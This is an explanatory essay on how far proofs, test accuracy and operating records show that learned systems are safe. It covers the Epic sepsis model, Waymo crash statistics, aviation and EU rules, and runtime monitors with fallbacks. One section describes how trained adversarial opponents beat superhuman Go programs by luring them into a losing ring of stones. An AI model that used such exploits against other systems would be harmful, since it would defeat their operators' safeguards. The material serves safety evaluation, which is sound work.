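In 2023, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed a more relevant bound, which they called "(almost) provable". It requires only unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. A program trains a second classifier to agree with the model on the old pictures and disagree with it as often as possible on the new ones. If the second classifier disagrees on none of the old pictures and 15% of the new ones, the model's error has risen by at most 15 percentage points, plus an allowance for sampling. This holds only if the true labels don't depart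 from the model's answers by more than the second classifier does, which nobody can check without labelling the new pictures.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so two runs of the same program can produce networks that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), because the training data and the test do not determine which of these networks a developer gets.

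Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy on the standard test set was about 76% for all of them, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A developer choosing among these copies by test score would have learned almost nothing about which coped best with pixelation.

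A classifier with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose features a and b both equal the label (+1 or −1) in every training and test example, and the classifier answers with the sign of

w·a + (1 − w)·b, for some w between 0 and 1.

Every choice of w gives 100% accuracy. Now suppose b describes a picture's background, and in use the background always points to the wrong label. The score becomes (2w − 1) times the label, so the classifier is always right when w = 0.9 and always wrong when w = 0.1.

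An ℓ∞ certificate doesn't distinguish these classifiers either. If each feature can change by up to ε, the lead can shrink by at most w·ε + (1 − w)·ε = ε, whatever w is, so all of them are certifiably robust for every radius below 1. Reversing the background changes b by 2, which is outside that radius.

An engineer could have caught the problem by requiring the right answer for every b between −1 and 1, because a verifier would then have rejected every w up to 0.5. But to write that requirement, the engineer must already suspect the background and have a variable that represents it, and no single pixel of a photograph represents the background.

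*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) also reports large differences in certified robustness between networks that differ only in their random starting point. A certified accuracy published for one trained network may therefore not hold for another that the same program produces.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems' hospital-records software included a model for predicting sepsis, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

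Wong and colleagues measured an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At the alert level the researchers studied, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, and it missed another 1,709 cases, or two-thirds of all sepsis cases.

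Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, a health-policy institute at the University of Michigan, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model may have been fairly accurate at predicting sepsis as billing codes define it, but the hospital didn't need that prediction.

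A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Those hospitals presumably have the greatest need for an early warning. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, so these results don't describe the current version.

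The original model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total to a probability. Such a model is trivial to verify. Anyone with its weights could calculate exactly how far a patient's measurements would have to change to start or stop an alarm, and could prove that a worse blood-pressure reading never lowers the score. Neither proof would have revealed that the scores barely separated sick patients from healthy ones. The researchers discovered this by measuring the model's performance on local patients, which any hospital with good records could have done before switching it on.

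### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat it. An opponent learned from repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

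Their first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a second opponent. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo apparently did not detect the danger in time. The second opponent otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but human experts learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

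KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but the researchers trained new opponents that beat every repaired program.

The table shows some of the win rates. KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 positions, it was already much stronger than the best human players.

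| KataGo version | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ring of stones | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | ring of stones | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, repaired | new version of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, repaired | new version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, repaired | KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |

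The first two results come from Wang and colleagues, and in the first, KataGo had the extra rule about passing. The next two come from *Beyond the Board*, written by the team that did the repair study, and the last comes from Tseng and colleagues. The repair helped, since the ring attack now wins only about a quarter of games against a deep search, but it left a new weakness unrelated to rings.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in a network that interprets error signals in a quantum computer. Retraining reduced successful attacks on the network's weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339, but lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then found and exploited a different weak point.

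No existing certificate could have ruled out the ring attack. Small-distance robustness makes little sense in Go, where moving one stone can change the best move. A full proof would have to cover how KataGo responds to any legal sequence of moves, and Go has about 10^172 possible positions. The only complete repair was the rule about passing, which worked because engineers could state it exactly and enforce it outside the network. A similar rule for rings is harder to write. A program can easily detect that the opponent could capture a group on the next move, but by then it may be too late to save it.

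The Go results are a serious warning about measured performance, because KataGo's win rate against ordinary opponents did not predict its results against an opponent looking for a flaw. KataGo had proved its strength over an enormous number of games, including games against itself, and its developers could reasonably have expected this training to expose its weaknesses.

### The objection that certificates address the wrong failures

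None of the failures above came from a tiny change to an input, though most robustness certificates cover only such changes. Justin Gilmer and others argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that researchers had seldom identified a realistic attacker who would have to keep changes too small to see. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and the wind can also knock it over.

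They also pointed out that an attacker who is free to choose the input doesn't need to alter anything and can simply look for an ordinary picture that the model gets wrong. Certified training at the usual radius can make a model more vulnerable to this attacker. SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mislabels 45% of unaltered pictures, while the most accurate ordinary network mislabels 0.5%. The attacker would need about two tries against SortNet and about 200 against the ordinary network.

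Defenders of certificates regard small changes as a minimum test, since a network that fails on changes nobody can see should not be trusted with larger ones. This argument is convincing where attackers can alter the exact pixels, for example when they upload pictures to a filter that blocks illegal images, but less convincing when the test is used as a general measure of quality. In 2019 Dong Yin and others found that adversarial training helped networks with noisy and blurred pictures but made them worse on pictures with fog or low contrast. Training a network to pass the minimum test may therefore reduce its performance in ordinary winter driving conditions such as fog.

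The other reply is that researchers can widen the set of changes that a certificate covers. The masking defence of Xiang and colleagues did this for stickers. In the attempt to cover camera movements, each proof covered at most a hundredth of a millimetre of movement.

Widening a guarantee works only if someone can describe the changes in advance. Recht's team could not say exactly how their ImageNet pictures differed from the originals, even though they had collected them. Nobody had described the ring of stones to KataGo's developers before an attacker found it. The objection is therefore right about most of the failures in this section, and better verifiers alone would not resolve it. Certificates are still valuable against the changes they cover, and an operating record is little evidence about those changes if no attacker has tried them yet.

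### How much failure-free operation can show

Unlike a proof, an operating record includes whatever happens in use, at the rate it happens, even if no one anticipated it. It also covers the whole system, including its cameras, brakes and software. However, showing that a serious failure is rare requires a large amount of operation.

The rule of three, which testers can use to put an upper limit on a language model's rate of bad answers, also applies to driving. Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash, independently of every other mile. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

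Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to 224 million miles.

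If one death occurs, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate is 4.74/n instead of 3/n, so the fleet would need 435 million miles to match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement.

To show that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still need about 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such a low failure rate for software.

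They also rejected calculating the combined failure rate of several programs from tests of each one. The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and collecting evidence for that would again take an impossible amount of testing. For example, three programs that each fail once in a thousand hours, a rate that is easy to test, should all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours if their failures are independent. Independence is especially doubtful for neural networks, because Szegedy and colleagues found that networks trained separately made mistakes on some of the same altered images.

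The difficulty is much smaller for failures that are common or that the system avoids by a wide margin. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) noted that minor collisions were frequent enough for the company's 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board to reveal moderate or large differences, but severe collisions were not.

### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes crash data for its cars when they run without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five American urban areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

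| Crash type | Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | any injury | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | any injury | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | any injury | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | any injury | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | any injury | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
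| Single vehicle | airbag deployed | 54 | 0 | 100% fewer |
| Secondary crash | airbag deployed | 30 | 19 | not significant |
| Head-on | airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | not significant |
| All types | serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The two counts in the last row follow from Waymo's published percentage and its estimate of 55 fewer crashes.

The mileage is enough to settle most of these comparisons. For single-vehicle crashes with an airbag, none were observed, so by the rule of three the expected number is below 3 at 95% confidence. The figure for human drivers is 54, which makes the true reduction at least 94%. For serious injuries, the count is only three, but it is compatible with a true average of at most 8.8, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

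There have been too few head-on crashes to tell whether Waymo's rate differs from that of human drivers. Waymo's count of nine, against 13 expected for human drivers, is compatible with a true average anywhere from 4.1 to 17.1, so its rate could be anywhere from 68% lower to 31% higher. If the ratio of nine to 13 continued, Waymo would need roughly 870 million miles to show a difference. The difference in secondary crashes, in which the car is hit after an earlier collision, narrowly misses statistical significance, because the upper limit for Waymo's count of 19 is 29.7, just above the number expected for human drivers.

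Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test its rate of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but that figure assumed no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The crash counts under the same rule as all the others, even though the Waymo was stopped. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of proving that its rate is lower. The national rate is only a rough standard because it includes rural roads and motorways.

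Waymo's researchers have published earlier results from this record in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study covering 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. The next study covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo says it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, almost the same as the latest figures.

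### How fair the comparison is

Waymo chose the method, so its assumptions are worth checking. The method raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people, and many old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims to compare Waymo's taxis with recent car models driven by people. Over about 25 million miles, the taxis had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the recent models.

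An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a smaller overall reduction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports on 977 incidents involving several companies' driverless cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers.

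Results differed widely between cities in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The San Francisco figure may understate the reduction, because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers in the whole urban area. Waymo's own comparison gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis spend most of their time and where human drivers crash more often.

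Some differences remain in both studies. The human mileage data don't show the time of day, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. The results cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record supports a strong claim about those roads in those cities. Driving in a new city with icy streets would be another change of conditions like those that lowered accuracy in the cases above.

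It also applies to only one company. Teoh and colleagues note that other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

The record also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. If someone found a trick that reliably made a Waymo brake or swerve, it would probably work on every car with the same software, just as the ring attack works in game after game. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, which they would not be if people shared such a trick.

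### What software updates do to the count

The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Strictly speaking, the mileage count should restart with each release. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that researchers have long pooled different versions of other safety technologies, such as automatic emergency braking.

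Pooled results are reasonable for judging the company's effect on road safety so far, but they are weak evidence about the release on the road today. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the four cities for which it had also published December 2025 mileage. A release in service for six weeks would cover about 21 million miles. Human drivers would have about 79 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 14, so a release that had lost this advantage would soon be noticeable in the crash counts.

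Serious crashes are too rare for that. Human drivers would have about 4.4 of them in 21 million miles. If the new release had none over that distance, the rule of three would show only that its rate was at least 32% below the human rate, compared with 95% below in the pooled record. For deaths, one release would have to run unchanged for about 18 months without a death to reach 275 million miles.

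A bad update would also be slow to show up in the pooled figure. Suppose a new release ran for six weeks and had serious crashes as often as an average human driver. The total would rise from three to about seven, compared with 62 expected for human drivers, and the published record would still show a reduction of about 88%.

Insurers often deal with small samples by credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to driverless cars. The estimated rate for a new release is

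Z × (its own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the pooled rate), where Z = m/(m + k).

Here m is the release's mileage, and k is a constant that is small if earlier releases differed a lot from one another. With m = 21 million and k = 63 million, Z is 0.25, so the estimate relies mostly on data from earlier releases. This is a sensible way to set a premium, but it is partly circular as evidence for safety because it assumes that the new release resembles the earlier ones, which is what a safety engineer needs to find out.

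Some faults don't appear in crash statistics until someone is hurt. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin had counted about 20 cases, some after an update meant to fix the problem, and none had injured a child. Engineers could prove that the planning software never passes a bus once the perception system has reported its stop signal, but they would still have to measure how often the cameras and networks recognise the signal.

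Before releasing software, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument that combines simulations, road tests and other evidence to show that no unreasonable risk remains. It doesn't claim that its crash record shows a new release is safe enough. The crash record later serves as a check on the safety case, but for the rarest and worst outcomes that check comes after the software has changed.

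## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

Waymo can check a software release against its crash record after deployment, but aviation regulators must decide whether to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. They have never accepted accuracy alone as evidence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must also find a model's limits, identify where its confidence falls, and show that neither creates an unacceptable risk.

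The table lists the main rules and standards for learned models. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and the FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Document | Covers | Standing in October 2026 | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | aviation AI that assists or works with people | guidance, in use | optional |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | the same | draft rules | absent from EASA's own overview |
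| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | adds advanced automation | draft guidance | absent from EASA's own overview |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | aviation AI | in preparation | usable as evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | high-risk AI | law, duties start in December 2027 | not required |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | neural networks in general | published, voluntary | explains how to use it |
| FDA change control plans | medical devices | in use | not required |

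### How aviation approves ordinary software

Authorities judge aircraft software mainly by how its developers wrote and checked it. DO-178C, the usual standard, assigns each program one of five levels, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at level A, every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts against the applicant even if it works. The standard doesn't require a measured failure rate, because nobody could test a program for billions of hours.

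A neural network doesn't fit this scheme, because no engineer could say which requirement any one of its thousands of parameters serves. Zietsman also blames non-determinism, but that is a less serious problem, because a network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input, apart from differences in rounding.

DO-333, a supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, and Airbus has done this for parts of its flight software. A proof about a network would therefore be a familiar kind of evidence, if someone can write down the property to prove.

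### What EASA asks for

EASA's approach, learning assurance, shifts much of the scrutiny from code to data and training. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge is guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs adequately on "unseen operational data".

Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, turned this into objectives. As Christensen and colleagues read them, developers should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, check the model against a formal specification, and show that its behaviour is stable and robust over the whole operational domain, including rare combinations of conditions.

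A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data its developers used. The simplest kind needs only a fresh test set. If a model has an error rate e on n independent test examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is below

e + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 100 errors on 10,000 images and δ = 0.001, the limit is 1% + 1.9% = 2.9%. This calculation works for a network of any size, but only if the test images come from the same conditions as those in service. The limit also applies to the average error rate, so it is closer to standard accuracy with a safety margin than to a robustness guarantee. Developers can calculate other limits from the training data and the size of the network, but for large networks these often exceed 100% and are useless.

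The requirement to cover the whole operational domain is harder to meet. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps. One suggested method is to divide the domain into boxes and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each.

Suppose engineers describe the conditions for a camera-based landing system by visibility, sun angle and distance, and divide each into five ranges. That gives 125 combinations of ranges. With ten such conditions there are 5^10, or almost 9.8 million, and one correct answer within a combination doesn't show that the network is correct throughout it. A verifier couldn't easily show that either, because the network's inputs are pixels rather than these conditions.

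EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the evidence it requires depends on how much authority a system has and on its effect on safety. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. According to Christensen's group, developers have so far shown that some learned models, including one that classifies runway signs, are compatible with the conventional process up to level C, the middle of the five software levels. More critical functions need additional methods.

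### Are proofs required?

EASA's guidance allows formal methods without requiring them. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied their use in a joint project called ForMuLA. According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help assess stability and robustness for several certification objectives, but the project's report recommends no particular method or tool. EASA also set up a research project, MLEAP, to recommend ways of meeting the agency's objectives.

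The newer drafts do not seem to change this. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking how an applicant has verified that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". The paper lists robustness testing among the evidence and doesn't mention formal methods. It presents both NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 to regulators, so it would probably have mentioned a requirement for proofs if either draft contained one.

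*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, similarly says EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty instead. Proposed Issue 03 would also count measured performance in a developer's favour, lowering the required assurance by one level for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, unless a failure could be catastrophic.

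Neither document is binding yet. EASA published NPA 2025-07, which contains draft specifications, acceptable ways of meeting them, and guidance, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*). The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. The consultation on Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) calls the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap, ended on 12 August.

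By 2023, without waiting for the final rules, EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a single product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also works case by case and plans to learn from the applications it receives.

An applicant who replaces tests with a verifier must also convince the authority to trust the verifier. DO-330 sets out how developers qualify such tools, and Zietsman notes that a changed tool needs requalification, to an extent that depends on the effect of the change. Research verifiers change every year. If the verifier outputs its proof and a small program checks it, developers could concentrate on qualifying the checker. Similarly, according to EASA's conference paper, AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

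### A standard in preparation and a traffic detector

The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint process standard for AI, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target date. By his account, developers would show that they have covered the operational domain rather than that their list of requirements is complete. They would trace the model to its data and training, rather than code to requirements, and state statistical limits on performance. EASA said in its 2024 concept paper that it planned to draw on this work when completing its own list of acceptable methods.

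Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers have already matched one kind of network to the draft standard: the Safety Net, which combines a network with a list of its mistakes. The original collision-avoidance table serves as a complete specification, so running the system on every entry checks every requirement. In their abstract, Christensen and colleagues write that EASA requires fully correct outputs over the whole grid, but in their introduction they write that the built-in protection exceeds EASA's requirements. The second description fits better with guidance that calls for generalisation bounds, which would be unnecessary if every answer had to be right.

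Camera systems have no such table. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual traffic detection among the uses of machine learning in aviation. The Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne developed one such system, PilotEye. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft, including ones that don't transmit their position, and point them out to the pilot.

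The evidence for such a system can be largely statistical because the pilot still keeps a lookout. If the system misses an aircraft, the pilot is no worse off than without the system, unless they have come to rely on it. Developers can also state the requirement as a detection distance rather than in terms of pixels. The FAA advises pilots that seeing, recognising and avoiding another aircraft takes about 12.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the system must therefore detect the other aircraft at least 1,250 metres away.

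Testers can fly a second aircraft with an accurate position recorder and count how often the system meets that distance. If it succeeds in all of 300 independent encounters, the miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. That may be enough for a system that assists a pilot, but it would be far from enough for one that steers the aircraft away unsupervised.

### The EU AI Act, ISO and medical devices

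Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans. The article treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem and requires developers to take suitable measures against them. The law sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness and doesn't mention proofs.

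The European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery among its high-risk systems. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 applies to aircraft indirectly, because Article 108 requires EU aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA gives meeting this obligation as one of the purposes of NPA 2025-07.

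Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a developer can check. If the Commission accepts a standard as harmonised, a system that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*, reached the public enquiry stage in May 2026, and its catalogue entry still marks it as not harmonised. A developer whose classifier is 40% accurate under attack can't yet use that standard to determine whether this is legally enough.

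ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is the standard that deals most directly with proofs. It covers four kinds of property: stability (the output stays the same under specified changes), sensitivity (how much the output varies), relevance (which inputs affect the result) and reachability (which states a system can get into). The methods include solvers, model checking and abstract interpretation, the family to which interval bounds belong.

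The standard helps an engineer describe a proof in terms that a customer or regulator can recognise, but it is voluntary. According to its ISO/IEC catalogue summary, precision requires computation, and formal methods may only complement other evidence. Its vocabulary also shares a weakness with label-free certificates, which don't depend on whether the answer is right. The ISO/IEC draft of the next part defines stability as producing "invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

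The clearest rule outside aviation concerns updates to medical devices. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Zietsman describes the plan as defining which changes the manufacturer may make and which performance limits would trigger a new submission. For cars, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) names ISO/PAS 8800 as an emerging specification for AI, but it is not a law.

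For example, a plan for a sepsis alarm might allow retraining on each hospital's own records if the area under the curve stays above 0.80 on a local test set and the alarm misses at most 20% of cases. A version that scored 0.63 would need a new application. The rule covers only measured accuracy, but it would catch the kind of failure researchers found at the University of Michigan's hospital. It also deals with part of the software-update problem, because each new version has to pass the agreed tests before release. Its value depends on the test set and on whether the limits match what doctors need.

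### A monitor and a simple fallback

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about a learned model by limiting the harm its mistakes can do. Lui Sha and others developed a design for this in the 1990s, called Simplex. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple controller that is verified, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover.

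The one-dimensional device from the earlier discussion of stability shows how to calculate the limit. Its distance x from the target grows by 20% a second, and its motor can push by at most 0.5. The simple controller recovers from any distance below 2.5. Now let an unverified network control the motor, with a monitor that checks the position once a second. At worst, the network pushes outwards as hard as it can, so the next position is 1.2x + 0.5. This stays below 2.5 only if

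x < (2.5 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.67.

If the monitor switches whenever x reaches 1.66, the device always recovers. The proof holds even if the network has billions of parameters or an attacker wrote it. But it assumes that the position reading is correct, the monitor runs on time, and the motor has no more power than its specification states.

The standards body ASTM International adopted this approach for aircraft in F3269, which it first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later extended. The standard describes a complex function surrounded by a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. The surrounding parts need a level of assurance that matches the danger, while the complex function can have less. Article 15 similarly allows fail-safe plans as a route to robustness.

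### An aircraft that taxis by camera

One use case in EASA's 2024 concept paper is an automatic taxiing system from a project with Boeing. Darren Cofer and others described runtime monitors for camera-guided taxiing in 2020. The following invented figures illustrate what such a monitor has to do.

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second along a straight taxiway and must stay within 8 metres of the centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images and steers it. A separate limiter uses inertial sensors to keep the heading within 5 degrees of the taxiway's direction. The fallback is to brake at 2 metres per second squared, which stops the aircraft in 25 metres.

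If the monitor needs up to a second to react, the aircraft travels another 10 metres first. Over 35 metres at an angle of 5 degrees, it drifts 35 × sin 5° = 3.05 metres sideways. The monitor measures the position with a separate sensor that is accurate to 1 metre, so it must switch when the measured distance from the centre line reaches

8 − 3.05 − 1 = 3.95 metres.

The aircraft then stops on the taxiway whatever the network does. With a sensor accurate only to 5 metres, the same calculation gives a limit of −0.05 metres, so the monitor would have to brake even when the aircraft seemed to be exactly on the line. Halving the speed cuts the sideways drift to 0.98 metres and raises the limit to 2.02 metres. The aircraft could then taxi safely with the poorer sensor, but measurement errors of more than 2 metres would cause needless stops.

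The safety of this design comes almost entirely from the conventional sensor and the brakes, so a sceptic could reasonably ask why an aircraft with a good position sensor needs the network at all. One reason is that steering smoothly along the line takes more precision than noticing large errors, which is all the monitor has to do. The aircraft can also wait if the sensor stops working.

### What a monitor can miss

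The taxiing monitor checks only the aircraft's position. If the network fails to recognise a baggage truck parked on the centre line, the monitor will not detect the danger before the collision, because the aircraft is still in the correct position. Engineers can add a radar that detects any large object ahead, but each monitor needs its own specification, and engineers can only specify the dangers they have thought of.

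A monitor also needs a source of information that doesn't fail when the network's does. If both use the same camera, a smear on the lens can mislead both. As with several programs that do the same job, engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent. Independence is easier to argue for a satellite receiver and a camera than for two networks trained on the same pictures.

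For some tasks, the only available monitor is another learned model, such as one that detects images unlike those in the training data. If it raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary images, at ten images a second, the aircraft would stop about every ten seconds. To keep needless stops to about one in every hundred five-minute journeys, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 300,000 images, if false alarms are independent. Developers can lower the rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more unfamiliar images. It may also miss errors on inputs that look familiar, such as the ring positions that KataGo misjudged, which consisted of ordinary stones on an ordinary board.

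An attacker could also exploit the monitor by jamming satellite signals to stop every aircraft with this design. Stopping them is much better than sending them onto the grass, but the attack would still succeed in disrupting the airport.

### When there is no safe fallback

Stopping is a good fallback on a taxiway but a dangerous one in the middle of a runway, where another aircraft may be landing at 70 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to act before the crossing begins. It could allow the aircraft to enter the runway only if a second controller, which doesn't use the camera, can finish the crossing alone. A design with several fallbacks needs a proof for each one and for the logic that chooses between them.

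An aircraft in flight can't stop. A pilot or an automatic system can abandon a landing and climb away, but only with enough height, speed and fuel. In collision avoidance, turning left, turning right or flying straight may each be wrong, depending on the other aircraft, so a fallback has to solve nearly the same problem as the network. Researchers have verified sets of safe actions that provide such a fallback for vertical collision avoidance, but this took a separate proof for that task.

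Cars can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a fallback manoeuvre can itself do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to a safe position at the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision, so it chose a fallback that would have been reasonable after a different kind of crash.

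Many designs use a person as the fallback. This works better for a pilot's traffic display than for a car whose driver has been reading for an hour and has two seconds to react. EASA warns in its conference paper that people may trust a system too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

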